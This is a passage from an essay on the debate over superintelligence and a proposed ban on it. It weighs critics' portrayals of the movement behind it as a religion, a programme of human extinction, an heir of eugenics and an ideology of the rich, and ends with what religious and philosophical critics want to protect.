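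People with such different politics could agree because the statement says only what not to build. It does not say who should own AI tools or what should happen to workers they replace. Its two conditions also suit both people who want a permanent ban, who can expect scientists never to agree, and people who want only a delay, who can expect them to agree eventually. A technoprogressive might like the demand for public consent because it gives everyone a say. Sutton could hardly accept it, because it would let humanity refuse to be succeeded.

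Suleyman's essay appeared fifteen days later. He admitted that nobody knows how to guarantee containment, which comes very close to the statement's first condition, but he concluded that Microsoft should build a limited kind of superintelligence. Whether the prohibition covered his project would depend on how limited the system turned out to be. Under the statement's distinction, a system that only diagnosed diseases would be a tool, but the general model it was built on might not be.

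Narayanan and Kapoor consider a ban premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence to be the sort of drastic measure that would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In a May 2026 essay, they call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harms, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the ordinary democratic process. A ban on superintelligence would act on anticipated harms. But a developer who lost control of its own system would be directly responsible for the result, and a legislature could pass the ban in the usual way. By their criteria, the ban would be less extraordinary than many restrictions meant to stop criminals from misusing AI.

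A ban would do little about gradual displacement, because even if every government enforced it perfectly, companies could keep replacing managers, clerks and officials with systems well short of superintelligence. Acemoglu's proposals on taxes and research are aimed at that problem, but Bannon, Rice and the others did not agree to them.

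## What critics say the movement is

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban but does not discuss why anyone wants to build superintelligence. Critics who have tried to explain the believers mainly describe them as followers of a religion, advocates of human extinction, heirs of the eugenics movement, or people whose ideology suits the rich. The comparisons with religion and eugenics concern where the beliefs came from, the charge about extinction concerns where they lead, and the complaint about wealth concerns who gains from them. The movement's forecasts could be true even if they have an embarrassing history and rich supporters, so each description needs its own evidence.

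### A religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which reads popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other enthusiasts alongside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, writings about how the present world will end. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found much the same story in the robotics books, with software in place of the purified body. Moravec expressed a similar estrangement, resenting his “very insistent drives” that took enormous effort to satisfy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), an essay by the political scientist Charles Rubin in The New Atlantis.

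James Hughes, a transhumanist himself, called the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect". Millennialists believe that a perfect age is about to replace the present one. Hughes wrote that most Singularitarians expect to be among the lucky few who merge with superintelligence, much as some evangelical Christians expect God to lift them to heaven before the disasters of the last days. Moravec described a similar danger for those left behind. He wrote that a being that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might become routine for humans who stayed too long on Earth. Hughes called Yudkowsky's institute the "messianic" version because it hoped that a few programmers could build a machine to save humanity from other machines.

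| Apocalyptic belief | Singularitarian counterpart | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| God will soon end the present age | Machine intelligence will soon end the human era | People cause the singularity, and they might fail to |
| The faithful receive perfect bodies | Uploaded minds run on durable hardware | Engineers would have to make it work |
| The wicked perish | Moravec's slow humans lose out to faster beings | They lose because they are weak, not because they disbelieve |
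| A saviour protects the faithful | A friendly superintelligence protects everyone | Its builders could get it wrong |
| Some readers calculate the date from scripture | Kurzweil calculates it from trends in computing | Anyone can check the data |

Hughes reports that most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison. He quotes a Wikipedia list of differences, presumably written by a Singularitarian, which includes reliance on evidence, uncertainty about the outcome, and no privilege for insiders. The first two hold up reasonably well. The third is true of Yudkowsky's principles, which required adherents to share the fate of the majority, but it is hard to reconcile with Moravec's views. Other believers don't mind the comparison. Kurzweil included a joke picture of himself as a street prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*. The futurist John Smart has compared his own forecast, that all people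 and machines will form a single mind, to the union with God that the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected.

In 2016 the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi described Singularitarians as a church with three dogmas: that some form of artificial ultraintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might well dominate humanity, and that the present generation's main duty is to prevent this or make it benign. He was equally critical of a rival church of “AItheists”, who are certain no machine could ever really think. But dogmas are beliefs that members may not question, and people in and around the movement have argued about all three for decades.

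Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in 2010 that engineers had created a new religion. He was less interested in whether its forecast was true than in its effects on ordinary users, who he thought would defer to machines and forget the human work the machines depend on.

A movement's resemblance to a religion can be weak evidence against its forecast, but it does not make the forecast false. Suppose someone gives the arrival of superintelligence a 50% chance. She thinks a movement around the idea would look religious 90% of the time if the forecast were false, and still 60% of the time if it were true, because people who really faced the end of the human era would also talk about salvation and doom. If she then learns that the movement does look religious, she should lower her estimate to 40%. Direct evidence about what machines can do could easily outweigh a change of that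 size.

How believers treat a failed prediction is a better test. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by October 1844. When nothing happened, some of his followers decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. Yudkowsky, by contrast, disowned both his forecast of a singularity by 2021 and the argument behind it. Economists are now trying to measure whether AI research speeds itself up enough to cause runaway progress, and their results could contradict the believers. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since the 1990s. If it has not arrived by then and he changes the definition to claim that it has, the comparison with Miller's followers will fit him well.

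*ASI as the New God* (2024) is concerned with the public rather than the movement. Its author fears a "technocratic theocracy", in which people believe whatever a godlike AI decides because it has already saved them from famine or war. The author proposes teaching critical thinking, making AI development transparent and preventing a monopoly over the technology, but doubts these will be enough. Such a theocracy could arise even if nobody who built the AI had religious feelings about it. A machine with an excellent record would deserve a good deal of trust, so it would be hard to tell when trust had become worship.

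### A programme of extinction

Rubin used the word “extinctionists” in 2003 for people who expected machines to replace humanity and wanted it to happen. He applied it to Moravec, to Kurzweil, and to Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who wrote a book called *Beyond Humanity*. Paul and Cox summed up the human condition as “First we suffer, then we die.” Rubin did not claim that machines could never match us, since he thought nobody could know that in advance. He asked whether the promised future would be good for anyone, and gave several reasons for doubt:

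- If posthuman life is as different from ours as its advocates promise, we can't know that it is better. One of our distant lemur-like ancestors could not have imagined a good human life, and would have been terrified to find itself living one.
- The person who uploads may not be there to enjoy the result. Moravec himself wrote that immortals would have to discard their memories and interests bit by bit to stay competitive, and that the main benefit of uploading was to “temporarily coddle” human sentimentality.
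- The machines need not be kind. Kurzweil expected roughly half of their computing power to go on security, so he evidently expected them to have enemies.
- Nothing in the theory of evolution obliges a species to help bring about its own disappearance.

If the lemur argument is right, we cannot judge the machines' world to be better or worse than ours. Rubin accepts that its superiority is an open question, but that uncertainty is still a good reason not to take an irreversible step towards it. He needs his second argument to justify calling Kurzweil an "extinctionist", because Kurzweil hopes that people will survive as machines. The label therefore assumes that a person does not survive uploading.

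Adam Kirsch, a poet and critic, drew the boundary even wider in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023). He grouped transhumanists with radical environmentalists and other pessimists who think the Earth, or the people on it, would be better off if humans stopped having children. The pessimists include the philosophers Patricia MacCormack, who calls for an end to human reproduction, and David Benatar, who argues that being born is always a harm. Kirsch thinks both camps expect the end of humanity's reign and welcome it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who has also written a book about transhumanism, objects that transhumanists do not want to abolish humanity so much as “force it into overdrive”, and that few things are more human than wanting to transcend the human condition.

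The objection holds for Kurzweil but not for Moravec, who expected robots to sweep the human race away. Kirsch groups Moravec with Benatar, but Benatar wants there to be nobody left to suffer, whereas Moravec wants a galaxy full of minds. Neither future would include people like us, but they would otherwise have almost nothing in common.

Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, offered a more precise classification in 2025. It separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people can fear dying without fearing being dead. Torres then sorts opinions into three groups:

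- Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in getting there. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered for it, nothing bad would have happened.
- Further-loss views hold that the absence of future people is an additional loss. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that humanity could have 500 trillion more members if it lasted another ten million years. Someone who counts all of them may regard a painless extinction as an enormous tragedy.
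- Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who hold them, including Benatar, still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley dread final extinction but would not mind terminal extinction. When these people warn about “human extinction”, the public thinks they are worried about *Homo sapiens*, but they may only be worried that nothing intelligent will replace us.

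Torres is right that "humanity" is ambiguous in these debates. Bostrom once defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. An AI that killed everyone alive might satisfy either definition, in which case humanity would not technically be extinct. Torres calls this kind of definition a trick, which seems unfair. These authors stated their definitions openly, and *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper, notes that philosophers use the word in many ways with no clear agreement on its meaning. But politicians and journalists who repeat the warnings about extinction rarely explain this, so it is reasonable to ask anyone who campaigns against human extinction what they mean by "human".

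The idea of terminal extinction is too broad, because it includes a species gradually evolving into another. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction, and some of our own ancestors probably disappeared this way without any disaster. If people used gene therapy for thousands of years until biologists no longer classed them as *Homo sapiens*, the species would have gone terminally extinct although no family had ever lost its children. Counting that as the same outcome as a massacre by robots makes pro-extinctionism look much more common than it is.

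Torres also holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. On that view, there would be little wrong with Derek Shiller's proposal if people stopped having children voluntarily and nobody minded. Torres can still object to Silicon Valley's plans because they are not voluntary, and wrote in The Nation that the tech elite intends to replace the human condition “whether you and I want this or not”. That is a strong objection to imposing the change, but not to humanity eventually having successors.

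The table applies the charge to the people Torres and Rubin name most often, along with Sutton and Bostrom.

| Person | What he has said | Does “pro-extinctionist” fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | We should engineer our own gradual extinction so that artificial minds can have better lives | Yes, without force |
| Sutton | Our extinction would be acceptable if we were holding the universe back | Yes, if that condition holds |
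| Faggella | A sufficiently valuable AI should determine the future instead of humanity | Mostly, but he rejects successors he thinks unworthy |
| Page | Digital life is a desirable next step, and by Musk's account extinction would be fine | Unproven, because the worst remark comes from Musk |
| Yudkowsky | He would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create caring, godlike minds | Not in practice, since he campaigns for a ban |
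| Kurzweil | People should merge with machines and live indefinitely | Only if uploading fails to preserve the person |
| Thiel | “I'd rather have my body” than exist as a program that simulates him | No, unless transforming people counts as extinction |
| Bostrom | Recklessly building a machine that could destroy humanity could be a crime | No, although his definition of humanity allows for replacement |

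Yudkowsky is the hardest case. Truthdig, which publishes Torres's articles, described Yudkowsky's book with Soares as hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" under concern for safety, but he has written publicly about his transhumanism since the 1990s. The hypothetical sacrifice shows how he ranks two outcomes, and doesn't mean that he is working towards either. But the ranking would start to matter if he ever came to believe that caring, godlike minds were within reach, and people who join him to protect the human species should know about it.

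Torres concludes that pro-extinctionism is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. The best evidence comes from insiders. Lanier told Vox, in an interview Torres quotes, that he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people, and that some of them won't have a “bio baby” in case it attaches them to the biological world. Lanier named nobody, and he may meet an unusual selection of people. Torres also counts Thiel and Altman, who want humans to change but have not called for them to disappear. Without them, the evidence suggests that pro-extinctionists are a well-connected minority. An anonymous survey of AI developers could show that Torres is wrong about the numbers if it asked about *Homo sapiens* by name.

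Accusing someone of wanting humanity dead can also put that person in danger. Hughes wrote in 2012 about an American Christian fringe that expected transhumanist technology to produce demonic hybrids, and about anarchist groups that had claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists in several countries. The anarchists' manifesto listed Thiel, Aubrey de Grey and the Singularity Institute as targets. Critics shouldn't stay silent for that reason, but they should make the charge against particular people and support it with what those people have said.

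### A descendant of eugenics

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper arguing that the effort to build artificial general intelligence continues the tradition of eugenics. Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Governments that listened to them sterilised people they considered unfit, and Nazi Germany went on to murder such people. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, which studies how to reason better. Effective altruists look for the ways of doing good that achieve the most, and longtermists give priority to the far future. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres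 and Gebru came up with the word while Torres was editing a series of articles on twenty-first-century eugenics.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sets out Gebru and Torres's historical argument. Early eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, could change the population only slowly, by influencing who bred with whom. In the 1990s genetic engineering made it possible, at least in theory, to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres regard the transhumanists of that decade as the second wave of eugenics. As evidence they cite a shared ancestry, overlapping membership, a common expectation of either utopia or doom, and the survival of the old prejudices.

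The historical link to eugenics is partly documented. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as an explainer by Globaïa notes. Some of the prejudice is documented too. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1990s email to the Extropians' list in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Gebru and Torres also point to support within these communities for Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and IQ, and to a general preoccupation with intelligence.

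These facts are damning for the individuals concerned. But Gebru and Torres claim that the prejudices are "pervasive", and quotations from leading figures can't show what thousands of members believe. A survey could test the claim by comparing members with people of similar age and education outside the movement. If members were no more prejudiced, the claim would fail.

Hughes answers the historical argument by pointing out that eugenicists wanted the state to decide who should breed, whereas nearly all transhumanists today fiercely oppose state control over reproduction and want genetic therapies to be available to everyone. This is a big difference, but if most parents chose embryos with the same fashionable traits, people without those traits could still become rare and despised without any government order.

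He also traces the wish to transcend human limits much further back. In 1486, the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling human beings that they could choose their own nature. Denis Diderot suggested in 1769 that sophisticated machines might have minds, more than a century before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Transhumanism has many intellectual ancestors, and an opponent can always pick out the worst. The link from Huxley to the modern movement is also fairly loose and may be little more than a shared word.

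Even if these ideas descend directly from eugenics, that would not settle whether they are true. Galton invented much of the mathematics of correlation while trying to show that talent ran in families, and researchers now use it to test whether software discriminates against Black patients or borrowers. An idea's eugenic history is relevant when the old value judgement survives along with the idea. Someone who thinks that a person's worth depends on her intelligence has inherited the worst part of eugenics, and a successionist who says that cleverer beings deserve the Earth comes uncomfortably close to it. The comparison is less fair to Faggella and Shiller, who rest their case mainly on consciousness and happiness.

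*Robots are Racist*, a hostile article in Pirate Wires, whose founder has worked for Thiel's investment firm, reduces Gebru's argument to a syllogism: all modern utopian thinking comes from eugenics, everyone building artificial general intelligence wants a utopia, and so they are all eugenicists. That would be a terrible argument, but it is not quite the one Gebru and Torres make. They claim that the ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, but they allow that many people working on AI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to them.

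That claim depends on the movement's funding. The paper names Musk, Thiel, Altman and Andreessen among the funders, along with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. By its account, they have given tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. But they have paid for very different things, so the figure is less informative than it looks. A large share of effective altruist money, including much of Moskovitz's, has gone to projects such as malaria prevention. Tallinn has paid for research on the dangers of AI, while Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among its enemies.

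Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, asks whether the label is informative. It seems to help explain the 2010s. Thiel met the founders of DeepMind through a Singularity Summit, and Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared superintelligence. Without those beliefs, the leading laboratories would probably look very different. The label is much less useful for explaining the present, because large public companies now pay for most of the data centres and their shareholders mostly want profits. Alibaba also aims for superintelligence, though it did not grow out of the Californian movement. Gebru and Torres could strengthen their case by finding an example of a company giving up profit for one of these ideologies.

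The bundle also groups together people who oppose one another. Yudkowsky wants to outlaw the technology that Verdon wants to build as fast as possible. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres's answer that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are “more or less identical”. This is partly true, since both groups include people who look forward to digital minds spreading through the galaxy. But that shared vision matters little to everyone else when one side believes that building the technology now would lead to disaster.

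Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for. In the paper's most useful argument, Gebru and Torres say that nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything, because there is no list of situations in which it has to work. They want developers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes instead. This argument does not depend on the paper's history of eugenics.

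### An ideology of the rich

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, describes a belief in technological salvation among the owners of the technology industry. Becker thinks the belief appeals to them because it treats every problem as one that technology can solve, makes them money, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. His title refers to the hope of endless growth.

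Some arithmetic supports Becker's impatience with that hope. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of energy. If this grew by 2% a year, in about 1,500 years people would need the entire output of the Sun. Some 1,200 years after that, they would need all the starlight in the Milky Way, which nobody could collect in time because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Growth has to slow down long before then. This limit undermines the larger promise that some believers offer as a reward for taking the risk, but it has no bearing on whether machines will overtake people this century.

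Douglas Rushkoff opens *Survival of the Richest* (2022) with a paid visit to a desert resort, where five very wealthy men questioned him about surviving the collapse of society. One asked how he could keep control of his armed guards afterward. Rushkoff thinks such people want to use technology to escape the consequences of what they have done to everyone else. But the story concerns five unnamed men with bunkers, and it doesn't fit any of the most prominent advocates of replacement especially well. Sutton and Shiller are academics, and Moravec worked as a university roboticist.

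Other critics study what executives say in public. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that AI executives combine the belief that technology is the main cause of social change with the belief that technological solutions are better than any others. Together, these beliefs leave little role for politics. The paper also finds that longtermism, with its concern for the far future, can either motivate warnings about AI or make building it seem like a duty.

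*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) closely examines a passage from a 2024 essay in which Altman described how, after thousands of years of discovery, we have "figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips that can think. Beginning with sand makes the result look like a natural process. The story leaves out the investors, contracts and business plans. People decided on each of these, but a reader who doesn't see the decisions won't think to ask who made them or whether they could have chosen differently.

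The review in The New York Review of Books extends this complaint to the fear of AI. The reviewer suggests that Musk's worry about machines making people obsolete is really a fear about capitalism, because it is the machines' owners who sack people. This is a good point about jobs, but it does not cover the possibility that the machines themselves escape human control, which could happen just as easily in a government laboratory.

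Several critics argue that talk of superintelligence serves as marketing, because a company that warns its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is very powerful. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres think the language of existential safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while evading responsibility for the harm they have already done to workers and users. They also point to the environmental damage from training large models, which falls mostly on the people who gain least from them.

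*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related explanation for why rich people worry about extinction: they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Someone who never has to worry that a faulty algorithm will refuse her a loan or identify her as a criminal may find it easier to concentrate on remote catastrophes. Even if this explains why rich people notice the danger, it does not show that the danger is imaginary. The same explanation would apply to rich people who worry about asteroid impacts, which are a real danger.

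*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the “humanity” in these plans has never really included Black and marginalised people, even when the plans promise to liberate everyone. In 2003 Rubin raised a similar objection from a conservative position, asking whether extinctionists have a Chinese peasant in mind when they describe what “we” will become, or whether such people are simply irrelevant to the future. Kurzweil would answer that the technology will become cheap enough for everyone, but people who have waited decades for clean water have good reason to doubt that forecast.

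The theory that talk of superintelligence is marketing explains optimistic promises, which help companies raise money, better than it explains warnings. It predicts that companies will welcome such talk and that people with nothing to sell will avoid it, but neither prediction holds up very well. Anthropic's shares fell when its employees' enthusiasm for handing power to AI became news. Geoffrey Hinton left a senior job at Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Altman now says that OpenAI does not want to build "entities to replace" people, which suggests that he sees replacement as bad for business.

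Researchers have also tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers, but critics could still be right that such warnings distract legislators, who may have time for only one AI bill.

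### What the critics want to protect

Most of these critics think the movement has a poor idea of what a human being is, but they disagree about what a better one would be. Religious critics have a definite answer. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It warns against idolatry, the worship of something people have made. It suggests that AI could be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak or at least appear to. It adds that people who worshipped a machine would ultimately be worshipping themselves and becoming slaves to their own work.

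It also describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body and lives in relationship with other people and with God. If that is right, Kurzweil's backup files would leave out most of what he hopes to save.

The usual reply to Geraci, that looking like a religion doesn't make a forecast false, doesn't answer the Catholic Church's objection. The Church also hopes for eternal life and a new world, but it thinks transhumanists look for them in the wrong place. Not all believers agree with the Vatican. According to Hughes, the Mormon Transhumanist Association thinks human technology may be one of the means by which God transforms people. Someone with no religious faith has little reason to accept either position.

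Rubin ends with a Jewish tale in which a pious carter dies and God grants his heartfelt wish to go on being a carter in the world to come. Rubin uses the tale to argue that transhumanists wrongly assume everyone shares their ambitions for better minds and bodies that never fail. Many people would accept a longer life if offered one, so the tale doesn't show that transhumanists are wrong about what people want, but it does give a reason to ask people rather than assume.

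Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, rejects replacement without claiming that human nature is fixed. In *The AI Mirror* (2024) she borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings are unfinished and have to keep making themselves. Her view is closer to Pico's speech than to the view of those religious conservatives who want to preserve human beings as God designed them. Transhumanists quote the same speech, and they could reply that becoming machines is the next thing for us to make of ourselves.

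Vallor argues that today's AI can't do that work for us. Developers train it on records of what people have already said and done, so it works like a mirror of our past, and a society that let AI decide its future would mostly repeat itself. She has also objected to calling machines "superhuman" when they complete tasks better than we do, because that assumes completing tasks is all there is to being human.

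Her objection to the word is a good answer to Page and Sutton, who treat greater intelligence as a step up. Her argument about the mirror is weaker. It applies to systems that learn from human records, but it might not apply to one that learned mainly from its own experience, which is what Sutton hopes to build. Such a machine might be something new, and it could go on making itself long after we were gone. People who value human self-making would still have lost something, because they wanted to take part in it.
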